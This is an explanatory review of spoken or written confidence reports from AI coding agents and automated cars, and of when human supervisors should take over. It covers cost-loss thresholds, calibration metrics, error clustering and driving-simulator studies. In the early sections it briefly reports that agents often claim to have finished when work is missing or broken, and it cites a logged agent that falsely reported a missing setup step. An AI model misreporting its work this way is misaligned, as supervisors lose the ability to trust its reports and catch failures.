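# Spoken confidence reports from AI agents and human handover decisions

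## What a confidence report is and what a supervisor must decide

A confidence report is an AI agent's statement of how likely it is to be right or to succeed. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, such as a program that repairs software or a self-driving car. The supervisor is the person who oversees the agent and can take control from it. Since no supervisor can inspect everything an agent does, confidence reports could direct attention to the work that needs it. They could also reassure supervisors so much that they stop checking the work, or come so often that supervisors ignore them.

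Suppose a coding agent works on a bug for twenty minutes and then writes, "I'm fairly sure this fix works." The developer supervising it is busy, perhaps with a second agent; tools such as *ParallelPilot* (2026) are built to help developers run several at once. The developer can check the fix, take over and finish the task by hand, or let the agent continue. Checking takes time. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on planning with coding agents, cites a study in which verification took up 22.4% of session time. But skipping the check is risky. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 41% said they often met agents that claimed to have finished while parts of the work were missing or broken.

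The supervisor could also be a driver who is watching a film while the car drives itself along a motorway. Roadworks come into view, and the car announces that it is unsure of the road ahead. The driver has the same three options as the developer but far less time to choose, because the car keeps moving, whereas a coding agent can usually pause while the developer finishes a sentence.

Some products already issue such reports. Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025), the announcement of a new version of the company's coding agent, describes a green, yellow or red rating that Devin gives at the start of a session, after it makes a plan and whenever it answers a question about the code. According to the company, tasks rated green are twice as likely as those rated red to end in a merged pull request (a code change that the team accepts). A developer cannot decide what to do from that ratio alone, because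 it would be the same for an agent that succeeds on 90% of green tasks and 45% of red ones as for an agent that succeeds on 20% and 10%.

### From the chance of failure to the takeover

A chain of five links connects the agent's situation to the final outcome:

1. the agent's real chance of failure on this run;
2. what the agent reports;
3. what the supervisor understands;
4. what the supervisor does;
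5. whether the takeover, the supervisor's act of assuming control, succeeds.

The agent may write "fairly sure" even if the fix has a 40% chance of failing, since language models are poor at putting odds into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found that their phrasing was generally consistent but badly matched to the actual probabilities. A developer can also misread well-chosen words. "Fairly sure" may mean 70% to one developer and 95% to another, and "works" may mean that the tests pass or that the bug is gone. A developer who reads the message correctly may still be too busy to act on it.

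Intervening can also do harm by disrupting a run that would have succeeded without help. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) makes this point about interventions by software rather than by a person. Timing also matters, because even an accurate report of low confidence is of little use after the agent has deleted a database. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, list "earliness" among the properties of a useful warning, meaning that it comes while recovery is still possible.

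Losses compound at each step between a failure and its rescue. If an agent flags 75% of its failures, and the supervisor understands 80% of those flags, acts on 80% of the ones understood and succeeds in 80% of those attempts, the supervisor rescues only about 38% of the failing runs (0.75 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), even though each step succeeds at least 75% of the time.

Most studies test one or two links. Research on language models concentrates on the first two. According to *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), it mostly measures whether stated confidence is reliable and seldom examines the decisions that follow. Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *From Calibration to Collaboration*, reviewed 40 methods for estimating a model's uncertainty and argue that current practice is rather poor at helping people make real decisions. Driving research tends to start with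 later links. Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, compared ways of conveying a car's uncertainty to 215 people in a driving simulator, analysing where they looked and how usable they found the designs. Where people look is relevant to links three and four but doesn't settle link five. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, sees the same gap in work on cars that converse with their drivers, where researchers have measured engagement and gaze but have not yet established what these contribute to the complete transfer of control.

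### Reports, requests, questions and explanations

"I'm unsure about the road ahead" is a confidence report, and the driver still decides whether to take over. "Take the wheel now" is a takeover request, which means the car's software has already made that decision and the driver has to act on it. Gerber and colleagues built their designs around this difference. A high level of displayed uncertainty meant that a takeover request had become likely if the situation got worse, and the request itself would follow separately.

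A clarifying question, such as "Should I keep the old file format?", seeks information and leaves the agent in control. Lin and colleagues base the choice between asking and handing over on the source of the doubt. If an instruction has several valid readings, the user can resolve it with an answer. If the agent lacks knowledge, it does better to look it up or defer to someone who can handle the case. Devin does not separate asking from handing over. Any rating below green prompts questions, and the developer's answers raise the rating. The higher rating is justified if the instruction was ambiguous, but if the problem lay in the code, the answers may have raised the rating without doing much to solve it.

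An explanation gives a reason, such as "I'm moving left because the right lane is closed." It need not include a probability, though listeners may infer one. Feng warns that plausible wording can change a person's confidence in a car even when the car's competence stays the same.

"Spoken" here covers both voice and written natural language. Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large Language Model Agents*, propose that agents express uncertainty through the full range of language and speech, not only numbers. Voice and text place different demands on the supervisor. A voice message can reach a driver who is watching a film, but it takes seconds to deliver, competes with other sound and is gone when it ends. Text stays on the screen, where a developer may reread it an hour later or miss it altogether. The agent may also proceed before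 anyone responds. By default, Devin waits thirty seconds for feedback on a plan before going ahead, according to the *Interactive Planning* page of Cognition's documentation. In a car, as Feng points out, every exchange takes attention and time while the vehicle continues to act, so a long, careful statement of doubt can use up time the driver needs to take over.

### What the supervisor should already be doing

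How much a confidence report can add depends on whether the supervisor is already watching. For cars, *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering body SAE International, sets out how the car and driver divide the work at six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, partial driving automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road throughout. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes the driver's duty as "You Drive, You Monitor". At Level 3, conditional driving automation, the car does all the driving while the feature is on. The driver may do other things but must take over when asked.

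The levels describe the role a driver is expected to play, regardless of what the driver actually does. A driver who watches a film is neglecting that role at Level 2 but is within the rules at Level 3. SAE calls the takeover request a "request to intervene", a notification that the driver should promptly begin or resume driving. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Level 3 Automated Driving*, an industry explainer, mentions rare cases, such as a mechanical failure, in which the driver must take over even though the feature may not request it.

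Developers mostly choose for themselves how to oversee an agent. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, which resembles Level 2. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a system for overseeing coding agents, 11 of 21 experienced users preferred check-ins at key milestones, which is closer to Level 3.

Researchers who study warnings distinguish compliance, which means acting when a warning comes, from reliance, which means leaving the system alone when there is no warning. A driver in a Level 3 automated car complies by taking the wheel when the car requests it, and relies on the car by watching a film between requests. This distinction is harder to apply to confidence reports, because a supervisor could treat "fairly sure" as a warning or as a reason to leave the agent alone. Each supervisor has to decide how low the reported confidence must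 be to count as a warning.

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. Alarm fatigue, which laboratory researchers call the cry-wolf effect, means responding more slowly or less often to warnings after many have proved needless. Wu and colleagues cite earlier findings that people monitor automation less closely when other tasks occupy them and pay less attention to warnings that repeat. Confidence reports could contribute to both problems, because supervisors may check less after many "fairly sure" messages turn out right and respond less to new doubts after many earlier ones prove needless.

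People who check less are not necessarily complacent, though. A developer who inspects one fix in twenty may be checking enough if the agent almost never fails and its failures are easy to undo. To show complacency, researchers have to establish how much checking the system needed, as well as that people checked less.

### Scoring the reports on ten runs

How much information a report carries depends on its calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. If an agent is well calibrated, 80% of the runs on which it reports 80% confidence succeed. Discrimination is how well the reports rank runs that will succeed above runs that will fail, regardless of the exact numbers.

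Ten invented runs, of which six succeed and four fail, show the difference. Three imaginary agents attach these confidence reports to the same runs:

| Runs | Outcome | Flat agent | Graded agent | Inflated agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | success | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 5 | failure | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 6–7 | success | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 8–10 | failure | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration, and a perfect score is zero. It is the average gap between a group's mean confidence and its success rate, where each group contains runs with similar reports and is weighted by its share of the runs. The graded agent reports 0.9 on five runs, of which four succeed (a rate of 0.8), and 0.5 on five runs, of which two succeed (0.4). Both gaps are 0.1, so ECE = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1.

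The Brier score is the average squared difference between report and outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better. For the graded agent, runs 1–4 contribute (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 each, run 5 contributes 0.81, and the other five contribute 0.25 each. The total is 2.10, and dividing by the ten runs gives 0.21.

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn success had higher confidence than a randomly drawn failure. AUROC is the share of these bets won, with ties counted as half. The graded agent's six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. The success had higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2, so AUROC = (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives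 1.0.

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat agent | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Graded agent | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Inflated agent | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.71 |

The flat agent is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell its failures from its successes. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the same case, a model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 0.6 confidence, to show that calibration does not imply discrimination. The verbal equivalent is an agent that adds "but I could be wrong" to everything.

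The inflated agent adds 0.1 to each of the graded agent's reports. This worsens its calibration but leaves its AUROC unchanged. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that AUROC depends only on the ranking. A supervisor who knew about the inflation could subtract 0.2 from every report and bring the ECE to zero. No such correction can help the flat agent, because its reports are all the same. Yet the inflated and flat agents have the same Brier score, which combines calibration and discrimination. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to state their confidence, reports ECE, AUROC and Brier score together, because a model can look well calibrated on average and still fail to separate successes from failures.

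Ten runs are far too few for a real evaluation. If run 5 had succeeded, the graded agent's AUROC would have been 0.86 instead of 0.71. That difference is about as large as the whole range, 0.70 to 0.85, that Yona and colleagues found typical of published results on factual questions. ECE has a further weakness, because its value depends on how the evaluator draws the groups. Lin and colleagues point out that this choice can change which method scores best.

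Suppose the developer, who has other work, has time to check only five of the ten runs. The flat agent's reports give no basis for choosing among them, so five checks catch two of the four failures on average. With the graded or inflated agent, checking the five runs with the lowest reported confidence catches three. The missed failure is run 5, to which both agents gave their highest confidence. Whether catching one more failure justifies reading the reports depends on how long a check takes and how much harm a missed failure does.

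## The theory of when a report should trigger a takeover

A supervisor who hears a confidence report can take over or leave the agent alone. Let *p* be the probability that the run will fail, given the report. Let *L* be the loss from a failure that nobody handles, and *C* the cost of a takeover, such as an hour of a developer's time. A takeover may come too late to prevent the whole loss, so let *s* be the share it prevents.

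Leaving the agent alone has an expected cost of *pL*. Taking over costs *C* for certain, plus whatever part of the loss the takeover fails to prevent, which is *p*(1 − *s*)*L* on average. A supervisor who wants the lowest expected cost should therefore take over when

*C* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to *p* > *C*/(*sL*).

Meteorologists use the same reasoning, which they call the cost-loss model, to decide when a forecast justifies a precaution.

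Suppose *C* is 2 and *L* is 20, in the same unit. If a takeover prevents the whole loss (*s* = 1), the threshold is 10%. When a well-calibrated agent reports 85% confidence, the chance of failure is 15%, so the supervisor should take over. If a takeover prevents only half the loss (*s* = 0.5), the threshold rises to 20%, and the supervisor should let the agent continue.

### Two reports on the same runs

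Suppose an agent makes 2,000 runs and fails on 100 of them (5%). Without a report, the supervisor's best policy is never to take over, which has an average loss of 1.00 per run (0.05 × 20), compared with 2.00 for always taking over. The table compares two reports that could improve on that policy, with *s* = 1.

| | Strong report | Weak report |
|---|---|---|
| Failures preceded by a warning | 80 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
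| Successes preceded by a warning | 190 of 1,900 | 855 of 1,900 |
| Chance of failure after a warning | 80/270 = 30% | 55/910 = 6% |
| Chance of failure after silence | 20/1,730 = 1.2% | 45/1,090 = 4.1% |
| Average cost if the supervisor obeys every warning | 0.47 | 1.36 |

With the strong report, the supervisor makes 270 takeovers at a loss of 2 each and misses 20 failures at a loss of 20 each. The total loss is 940, or 0.47 per run, less than half the loss with no report. With the weak report, taking over at every warning gives a larger loss than never taking over. The chance of failure after a warning is only 6%, below the 10% threshold, so the supervisor should ignore the warnings.

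Better calibration would not make the weak report useful. Even if the agent replaced each warning with an accurate "6% chance of failure" and each silence with an accurate "4%", the supervisor would still leave every run alone. A report is useful only if it moves some runs across the threshold, which depends on the supervisor's costs as well as on the agent. The graded agent in the earlier ten-run example failed on 20% of its high-confidence runs and 60% of the rest. At a threshold of 10%, its supervisor should take over every run. At 30%, the supervisor should take over all but the high-confidence runs.

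The supervisor's readiness matters as much as the quality of the report. If *s* falls to 0.5, perhaps because the driver has been watching a film and reacts late, the strong report loses three-quarters of its value, cutting the average cost only from 1.00 to 0.87. Even a perfect report, one that warns before every failure and at no other time, would leave this driver with an average cost of 0.60, which is higher than a fully ready driver's with the strong report. Once *s* drops below about 0.34, the threshold rises above 30% and even the strong report's warnings are no longer worth acting on.

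### Why most warnings are false

Of the strong report's 270 warnings, 190 are false, even though the agent warns before 80% of failures and only 10% of successes. This happens because successes outnumber failures 19 to 1. A warning is eight times as likely before a failure as before a success, so the odds of failure after a warning are 8 to 19.

If the agent improved to fail on only 1% of runs and its warnings remained as discriminating, those odds would fall to 8 to 99. The chance of failure after a warning would then be about 7.5%, and the supervisor should stop taking over in response to warnings. Warnings that were worth acting on may therefore stop being so as an agent becomes more reliable.

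Warnings can still be worth acting on when most of them are false. At a threshold of 10%, a supervisor breaks even with nine needless takeovers for each useful one. Guidance from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, states that a forecast's value relative to a perfect one is highest for users whose ratio of cost to loss equals the base rate of the event. This maximum equals the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, so the strong report can deliver at most 70% of what a perfect report would save, and the weak one at most 10%.

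The arithmetic also assumes that supervisors always obey warnings. Roulston and Smith (2004) changed the cost-loss model so that users comply less as false alarms increase, and found that it can then be better to warn only at a probability above the cost-loss ratio. Suppose a stricter setting of the strong report gave warnings before 65% of failures and 4% of successes. If supervisors obeyed every warning, its cost would be 0.49, slightly above the original setting's 0.47. But if they obeyed 80% of the stricter setting's warnings and only 60% of the original's, the costs would be 0.59 and 0.68, respectively. Roulston and Smith found that a higher threshold helps most when highly confident forecasts are fairly frequent and users are moderately intolerant of false alarms.

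### Takeovers that spoil a good run

The formula so far includes only the *C* wasted by a needless takeover, but it can also break a run that would have succeeded. If this happens in a share *d* of such runs, with a loss of *L* each time, the threshold becomes (*C*/*L* + *d*)/(*s* + *d*). In the worked example, a *d* of 5% raises the threshold from 10% to about 14%.

When the burden of the takeover itself is negligible, the threshold reduces to *d*/(*s* + *d*). Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested this condition on software interventions in *The Intervention Paradox*. They trained a small language model as a critic to predict when an agent would fail. When the predicted chance of failure was high enough, the software either undid the agent's last action or gave the agent a warning. The critic distinguished failures from successes very well, with an AUROC of 0.94. Yet on a set of multi-step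 questions, the interventions cut one agent's success rate from 64% to about 38%, and no version of them raised any agent's success rate above its unaided level. Recalibrating the critic did not change that, and neither did moving the trigger point anywhere between 0.4 and 0.9, which the researchers tried with one agent.

Interventions helped in a simulated household where the agents failed at most tasks. In a 50-task pilot, one agent failed about 89% of the time. Intervening turned 12% of its failures into successes and 56% of its successes into failures. At those rates, intervening helps only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time, so the rule predicted a small gain. On the full set of 202 tasks, the largest statistically significant gain was 2.8 percentage points.

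A developer who takes over can do far more than undo one step, so they would probably rescue more than 12% of failures and spoil fewer than 56% of successes. The figures therefore don't apply to human supervisors, but a team could use the same method to measure its own rates. It could run a few dozen tasks with and without takeovers before deciding when its developers should step in.

### Compliance, reliance and the supervisor's own evidence

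In the worked example, deciding what to do after a warning is separate from deciding what to do during silence. Meyer based the distinction between compliance and reliance on this separation in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), using the example of a cockpit warning of ice in the carburettor, which can make an engine fail. How readily the pilot complies with the warning should depend only on how often there is ice when it comes on, and how far the pilot relies on the system while it is silent should depend only on how often silence means there is no ice.

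Researchers call these two frequencies the positive and negative predictive values. For the strong report they are 30% and 98.8%. A supervisor makes two separate judgements, comparing the chance of failure after a warning and the chance of failure after silence with the same threshold. If a car often requests a takeover for no reason but has never missed a hazard, its driver has grounds to doubt the requests but no grounds to watch the road between them. In practice, people do not keep the two judgements apart. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) reports that frequent false warnings also reduced reliance.

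Supervisors usually also have their own evidence. A developer may notice an odd change in the code, or a driver may see cones ahead. In *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, Meyer and Kuchar (2020) use signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under noisy evidence, to work out how a warning should change the amount of such evidence a person requires before acting. They express this amount as the ratio of how common the evidence is in failing runs to how common it is in successful ones.

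In the worked example, that ratio is 2.1 without a report. After a warning from the strong report, it drops to 0.26, so the developer should take over unless the work looks distinctly healthy. After silence, it rises to 9.5, and only a glaring fault justifies a takeover. The weak report changes the ratio little, to 1.7 after a warning and 2.6 after silence. A supervisor with independent evidence should therefore give even the weak report a little weight, although its warnings alone never justify a takeover.

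The benefit of combining a person with a warning system is often small. Meyer and Kuchar use *d*′ to measure how well each separates signals from noise. It is the distance between the average signal and the average noise in standard deviations, and a *d*′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76. If the person and the system each have a *d*′ of 1, the best possible combination reaches about 1.3. If the system's *d*′ is only 0.5, the pair reaches 1.08, and a person who trusts the system too much can do worse than one working alone. If the system's *d*′ is 2, adding the same person raises it only to 2.06.

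These figures are upper limits because they assume the person and the system make errors independently. A developer who reads the agent's own summary of its work is likely to share its mistakes. The calculations also cover only on-off warnings. A graded report can carry more information because it distinguishes levels of doubt.

### Failures that come in clusters

The threshold rule treats each run as independent, with a fixed base rate, but during a long task one mistake can cause the next. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that misreads a failing test, edits the wrong file and then misdiagnoses the resulting output. The paper models when a person should take control of such an agent, how much checking is worthwhile and when the agent should get control back.

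The model describes errors as a Hawkes process, in which every event temporarily makes further events more likely. In its simplest form the error rate at time *t* is

*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *φ*(*t* − *tₖ*),

where *μ* is the baseline rate, *tₖ* is the time of each past error and *φ* is the extra risk that an error adds, which fades as time passes. Yan and colleagues track false statements about the project separately from invalid actions, and let each kind raise the rate of the other. In one session from their data, an agent tried to read a script through a wrong path, although an earlier search had shown where the file was. Three minutes later it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already inspected the code that contained it.

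To test whether past errors help predict later ones, the researchers identified errors in 163 logged sessions of coding agents from five software projects. They fitted a Hawkes model to some sessions and tested it on 78 others, which contained 52 errors. They compared it with a baseline model that had the same information about context and session length but ignored past errors. The Hawkes model's log-likelihood for the timing and type of the errors was 15.3 natural-log units higher (90% interval 6.1 to 25.2), which means it gave each error about 1.3 times the likelihood on average. The model that used past errors also did better in a similar comparison on 950 benchmark runs.

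This is moderate evidence that agents' errors cluster. Only eight of the 78 test sessions contained more than one error, and the gain appeared in four of the five projects. The researchers had also explored the same data before choosing this test. With an earlier split that left 26 sessions for testing, the 95% interval for the gain included zero.

When errors cluster, the chance of failure that a warning implies depends on when the warning comes. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of its steps in a quiet spell and on 5% just after an error. A warning with the strong report's hit and false-alarm rates would imply a 7.5% chance of failure in the quiet spell and 30% after the error. With a threshold of 10%, the supervisor should take over if the warning comes just after an error but not if it comes in a quiet spell, even if the agent uses the same words.

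In the second half of the work, Yan and colleagues used a simulation instead of logs to study what the supervisor should do. The simulated project alternates between an autonomous AI and a person who works with AI help. The person costs more but can check the work, and checking is assumed to make one error less likely to lead to another. A learning algorithm chose how much to check and how urgently to switch, balancing project quality against the costs of work, checking, risk and handovers.

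Its policy scored better than leaving either side permanently in charge. When the AI started in control, the policy scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for the AI alone. When the person started in control, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for the person alone. Without a record of when past errors occurred, the same algorithm scored −97.2 when the person started in control, which is worse than never handing over.

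The best amount of human control varied widely with the assumptions. When the AI started in control and errors triggered further errors at half the standard strength, the learned policy gave the person control 0.9% of the time. At 1.5 times the standard strength, the share was 73.6%. Raising the penalty for using the person's time from 0.75 to 1.25 times its standard value reduced the share from 76.0% to 13.7%. Doubling the penalty for each handover made whichever side started in control more likely to keep it.

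The simulation involved no people, and the logs do not establish that human checking interrupts chains of errors as the model assumes. The model also lets the supervisor see each error as it happens, whereas reviewers identified the logged errors afterwards, sometimes using later evidence. Switches occur at random times around the chosen rate, so the policy does not cover emergencies that need an immediate takeover. The supervisor responds to observed errors, not to any confidence the agent reports. A confidence report would add most to such a model if it revealed a rising risk before the first visible error.

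### How drivers decide on a car's suggestions

All these rules describe an ideal supervisor, and people tend to fall short of that ideal even without time pressure. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, studied how people use diagnostic aids. According to its title, operators use such aids less efficiently as the aids become more useful.

In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) modelled how drivers respond when an automated car suggests what to do. They first asked 315 people in China to rate the outcomes of possible choices from −10 to 10. When the system correctly advised avoiding another car, avoiding it scored 5.57 on average and failing to avoid it scored −3.96. When the system correctly advised that there was no need to avoid anything, carrying on scored 2.77 and taking avoiding action anyway scored 0.25.

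The model weights these ratings by the car's stated accuracy and treats the choice with the highest total as optimal. If the car advises against swerving or braking and is right 60% of the time, swerving or braking anyway is worth 2.4 and carrying on is worth 0.1. At 90% accuracy, swerving or braking is worth 0.8 and carrying on is worth 2.1. The two choices have equal value at an accuracy of about 79%. This is a threshold rule like the one for takeovers, with people's ratings in place of *C* and *L*.

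Zhang and colleagues then compared the optimum with people's choices in a driving simulator. A voice stated the car's accuracy and later gave a suggestion about a collision, an overtaking manoeuvre or a route. With no time limit, 54 participants took an average of 3.5 seconds to decide, and the value of their choices fell 15% short of the optimum. Another 54 had a fixed time to decide, with the car's stated accuracy at 90%. Their shortfall was 24% with 2.5 seconds, 38% with 1.5 seconds and 49% with half a second.

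Under pressure, people followed the car's advice more often in the collision task and chose the cautious option more often when overtaking or selecting a route. One participant explained, "I have no time to think but to press what I hear." A driver in that position no longer weighs the stated accuracy against the consequences, so a more precise confidence report would make little difference.

The shortfalls are measured against an optimum that the researchers calculated from the average ratings in the first survey. A participant who cared more about safety than the average respondent could therefore choose consistently and still seem irrational. Participants pressed a key instead of steering. They also never learned whether a choice had led to a crash, so the experiment could not show how trust changes after false warnings. The car reported its general accuracy rather than its confidence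 about the particular situation.

Even so, the timing results matter when choosing between a confidence report and a takeover request. These experiments measured response time only from the end of the spoken report, and the participants were already watching the screen. A driver who has to look up from a film would need longer. When a car has only a second or two left, it would do better to apply the threshold itself and issue a takeover request. A confidence report suits a developer whose agent can wait, or a driver who hears it well before the roadworks.

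## Driving experiments that showed drivers the car's uncertainty

Researchers have built displays that show a car's uncertainty during the drive, before any takeover request, to give drivers time to respond. Most use a symbol, a number or a light instead of a voice. The tests usually take place in driving simulators, where the researchers decide in advance when the displayed uncertainty will rise and when the car will fail. These experiments can show how drivers respond to the display, but not whether a real car could detect that it was about to fail.

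### An uncertain face, seven bars and a heartbeat

In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) showed one group of drivers an uncertain face on the instrument panel whenever the traffic was hard to interpret, such as when the car ahead was straddling two lanes. A second group drove without the symbol. Both groups had other tasks to do, and the car never requested a takeover, so the drivers had to decide when to step in. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol kept a longer time to collision, which is the number of seconds before the car would hit something if nothing changed. They also knew more about the car's limits and yet trusted it more.

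Helldin and colleagues (2013) used seven bars to show how well the car was coping at that moment. According to Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) in *Automation Transparency*, drivers with the bars looked away from the road for longer than drivers without them, but still took over faster. A good display should have this effect, because drivers who can tell when the car needs watching can save their attention for those times. But the bars lowered trust, whereas the face had raised it. Gerber and colleagues note that Helldin's team argued the lower trust was a better match for the car's abilities. Average trust is not enough to judge this, since a useful display should make trust rise and fall with the car's reliability.

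Kunze and colleagues tested an uncertainty display with 34 drivers. A simulated Level 3 car drove itself along a British motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes while the driver solved visual search puzzles on a tablet. The researchers used fog as the reason for the car's uncertainty because droplets scatter the laser pulses that some automated cars use to sense their surroundings. One group saw a stylised heartbeat on the instrument panel, with the rate printed beside it. The rate climbed from 50 to 140 beats per minute as visibility dropped from about 1,000 metres to 90, and the screen flashed red at each increase. The other group travelled through the same fog without the display.

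Both groups could see the fog, but only the drivers with the heartbeat display adjusted to it. As visibility fell, they trusted the car less, solved fewer puzzles and looked at the road more. In the other group, neither trust nor puzzle-solving varied with the fog. The briefing had warned everyone that automated cars can fail, but drivers without the display apparently did not treat fog as a reason to expect failure.

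Each driver then faced a single failure, in which the car approached a stopped vehicle while another car was passing on the right. The driver's car issued a takeover request seven seconds before it would have collided. At their closest, drivers with the heartbeat were on average 2.77 seconds from a collision, compared with 1.64 seconds for the others. They also swerved less sharply, with a peak sideways acceleration of 1.64 m/s² instead of 2.45 m/s².

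Reaction times differed much less. Drivers first moved the wheel or pedals 2.09 seconds after the request with the heartbeat and 2.36 seconds without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The display seems to have helped drivers choose a better manoeuvre, even if they did not start it sooner. A test midway through the drive supports this reading. When the researchers froze the simulator, blanked its screens and asked about the surrounding traffic, drivers with the heartbeat gave more correct answers.

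The size of the benefit is uncertain, as the published statistics imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 2.1 seconds for the difference in closest approach. The heartbeat had also been at its maximum for 40 seconds before the request, which gave drivers a long and accurate warning. A real car might cross many foggy stretches without failing.

Drivers who had the display also reported working harder, and they solved fewer puzzles than the other group even while the heartbeat was at its slowest. Before the takeover request, they spent about 12% of their viewing time on the display. They had to keep checking it for changes, and in interviews they said they particularly disliked this. Kunze and colleagues doubt that people would keep up the effort over longer use if the car performed safely. They cite a longer-running simulator study by Large and colleagues (2017), in which prolonged monitoring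 of an uncertainty display led drivers to miss changes.

### Displays that drivers need not watch

In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, Kunze (2019) tried to remove this burden with a new display, a strip of light along the top of the centre console that drivers could notice without looking straight at it. The strip stayed dark when uncertainty was very low. As uncertainty rose, the light changed colour and grew wider, and the driver's seat vibrated.

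In preliminary tests of the vibrating seat, pilot participants found the word "uncertainty" ambiguous, so Kunze asked instead whether a vibration meant that the car was "struggling" more or less than before. The clearest pattern scored 5.7 out of 7 for "more" and 2.2 for "less", and every other pattern also scored higher for "more" than for "less". The seat could therefore warn drivers that the car's uncertainty had increased, but could not tell them that it had decreased.

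In the main experiment, 24 drivers each drove twice, once with the light and seat and once with the heartbeat. Each drive contained one failure, again with a seven-second takeover request. With the light and seat, drivers were 3.50 seconds from a collision at their closest, compared with 2.50 seconds with the heartbeat. At the highest level of uncertainty, they looked at the road for 45% of their viewing time, compared with 32% with the heartbeat, and at the display for about 1%, compared with 8%. They rated the mental demand of the light and seat at 3.1 out of 7 and that of the heartbeat at 5.3, and 20 of the 24 preferred the light and seat. One driver said of changes in the heartbeat's number, "I wasn't confident that I would notice".

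The one-second gain is almost as large as the gap between the heartbeat display and no display in the first experiment. How the car shows its uncertainty may therefore matter about as much as whether it shows it at all, although both estimates come from small groups. Every driver in the follow-up had a display, so the results can only be used to compare the two designs. The follow-up also changed the light and the vibration together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Drivers spent less time looking at the new display but did not solve significantly more puzzles with it.

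In another of Kunze's experiments, 20 drivers used both a display that showed a single overall level of uncertainty and one that showed uncertainty about steering and speed separately. The extra detail made no significant difference to takeovers, and the drivers were divided on it.

Gerber and colleagues tested a display on drivers who were watching short documentaries, a more absorbing task than puzzles. The videos played on a head-up display, a transparent image over the road ahead, during a 14-minute automated drive. One group saw only the video. A second also saw bars beside it that grew and turned from green to red as the car's uncertainty increased. For a third group, a message to check the environment replaced the picture when the car was uncertain. A fourth group had both the bars and the interruptions.

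Drivers with only the bars watched the video for an average of 512 seconds, compared with 473 seconds for those with no uncertainty display. Gerber and colleagues describe the bars as having a negative effect when used alone, perhaps because drivers relied on them instead of monitoring for themselves. The evidence for this effect is weak, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from 48 seconds less viewing to 126 seconds more. The bars could have made drivers either more or less attentive.

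Interruptions to the video had a clearer effect, cutting viewing to 376 seconds, or 355 when combined with the bars. Both groups also watched less during the calmer periods, when the video was playing for everyone, so the loss of the picture does not fully explain the drop. Like the vibrating seat, an interruption reaches drivers who have not chosen to look for a warning. However, nobody had to take over the driving. The drive was filmed footage, and participants pressed a button when they spotted signs that the researchers had added to it.

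### When the display is wrong

In both of Kunze's comparisons with the heartbeat, the car failed while its displayed uncertainty was at the maximum, so drivers had little reason to doubt the display. In *An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications*, Tijerina, Blommer and colleagues (2016) varied how often a failure followed a warning. Their 34 volunteers spent 32 minutes on a simulated highway with 16 stretches where the car might lose track of its lane. A notification of reduced confidence meant that the driver should be especially vigilant but did not have to take over. The researchers describe deciding when to notify drivers as a policy choice, because it depends on the costs and benefits of keeping the automation on.

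For some drivers, notifications matched the car's failures perfectly, while for others a smaller share of notifications was followed by a failure. The experiment also varied whether drivers could see why the car had begun to drift, and whether it drifted towards busy traffic or a wide shoulder.

When notifications were often false and the cause of the drift was hidden, drivers were least likely to take over before the drift began. Some drivers in this condition also responded later. Late responses were rarer when every notification was followed by a failure. Tijerina and colleagues discuss the results as a cry-wolf effect.

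Under the cost-loss rule, drivers who have learned that the car usually doesn't drift after a notification are right to take over less readily, but the danger is that they will be slow when it does. A more troubling result is that the low rate of early takeovers did not depend on where the car was heading. A drift into traffic could cause a much larger loss than a drift onto a shoulder, so drivers should act on a smaller chance of it. However, there were only about four drivers for each of the eight combinations of the three factors, too few to measure how the factors interact. Drivers judged the notifications useful and acceptable in every condition, despite the low rate of early takeovers, so a favourable rating is poor evidence that a warning improves takeovers.

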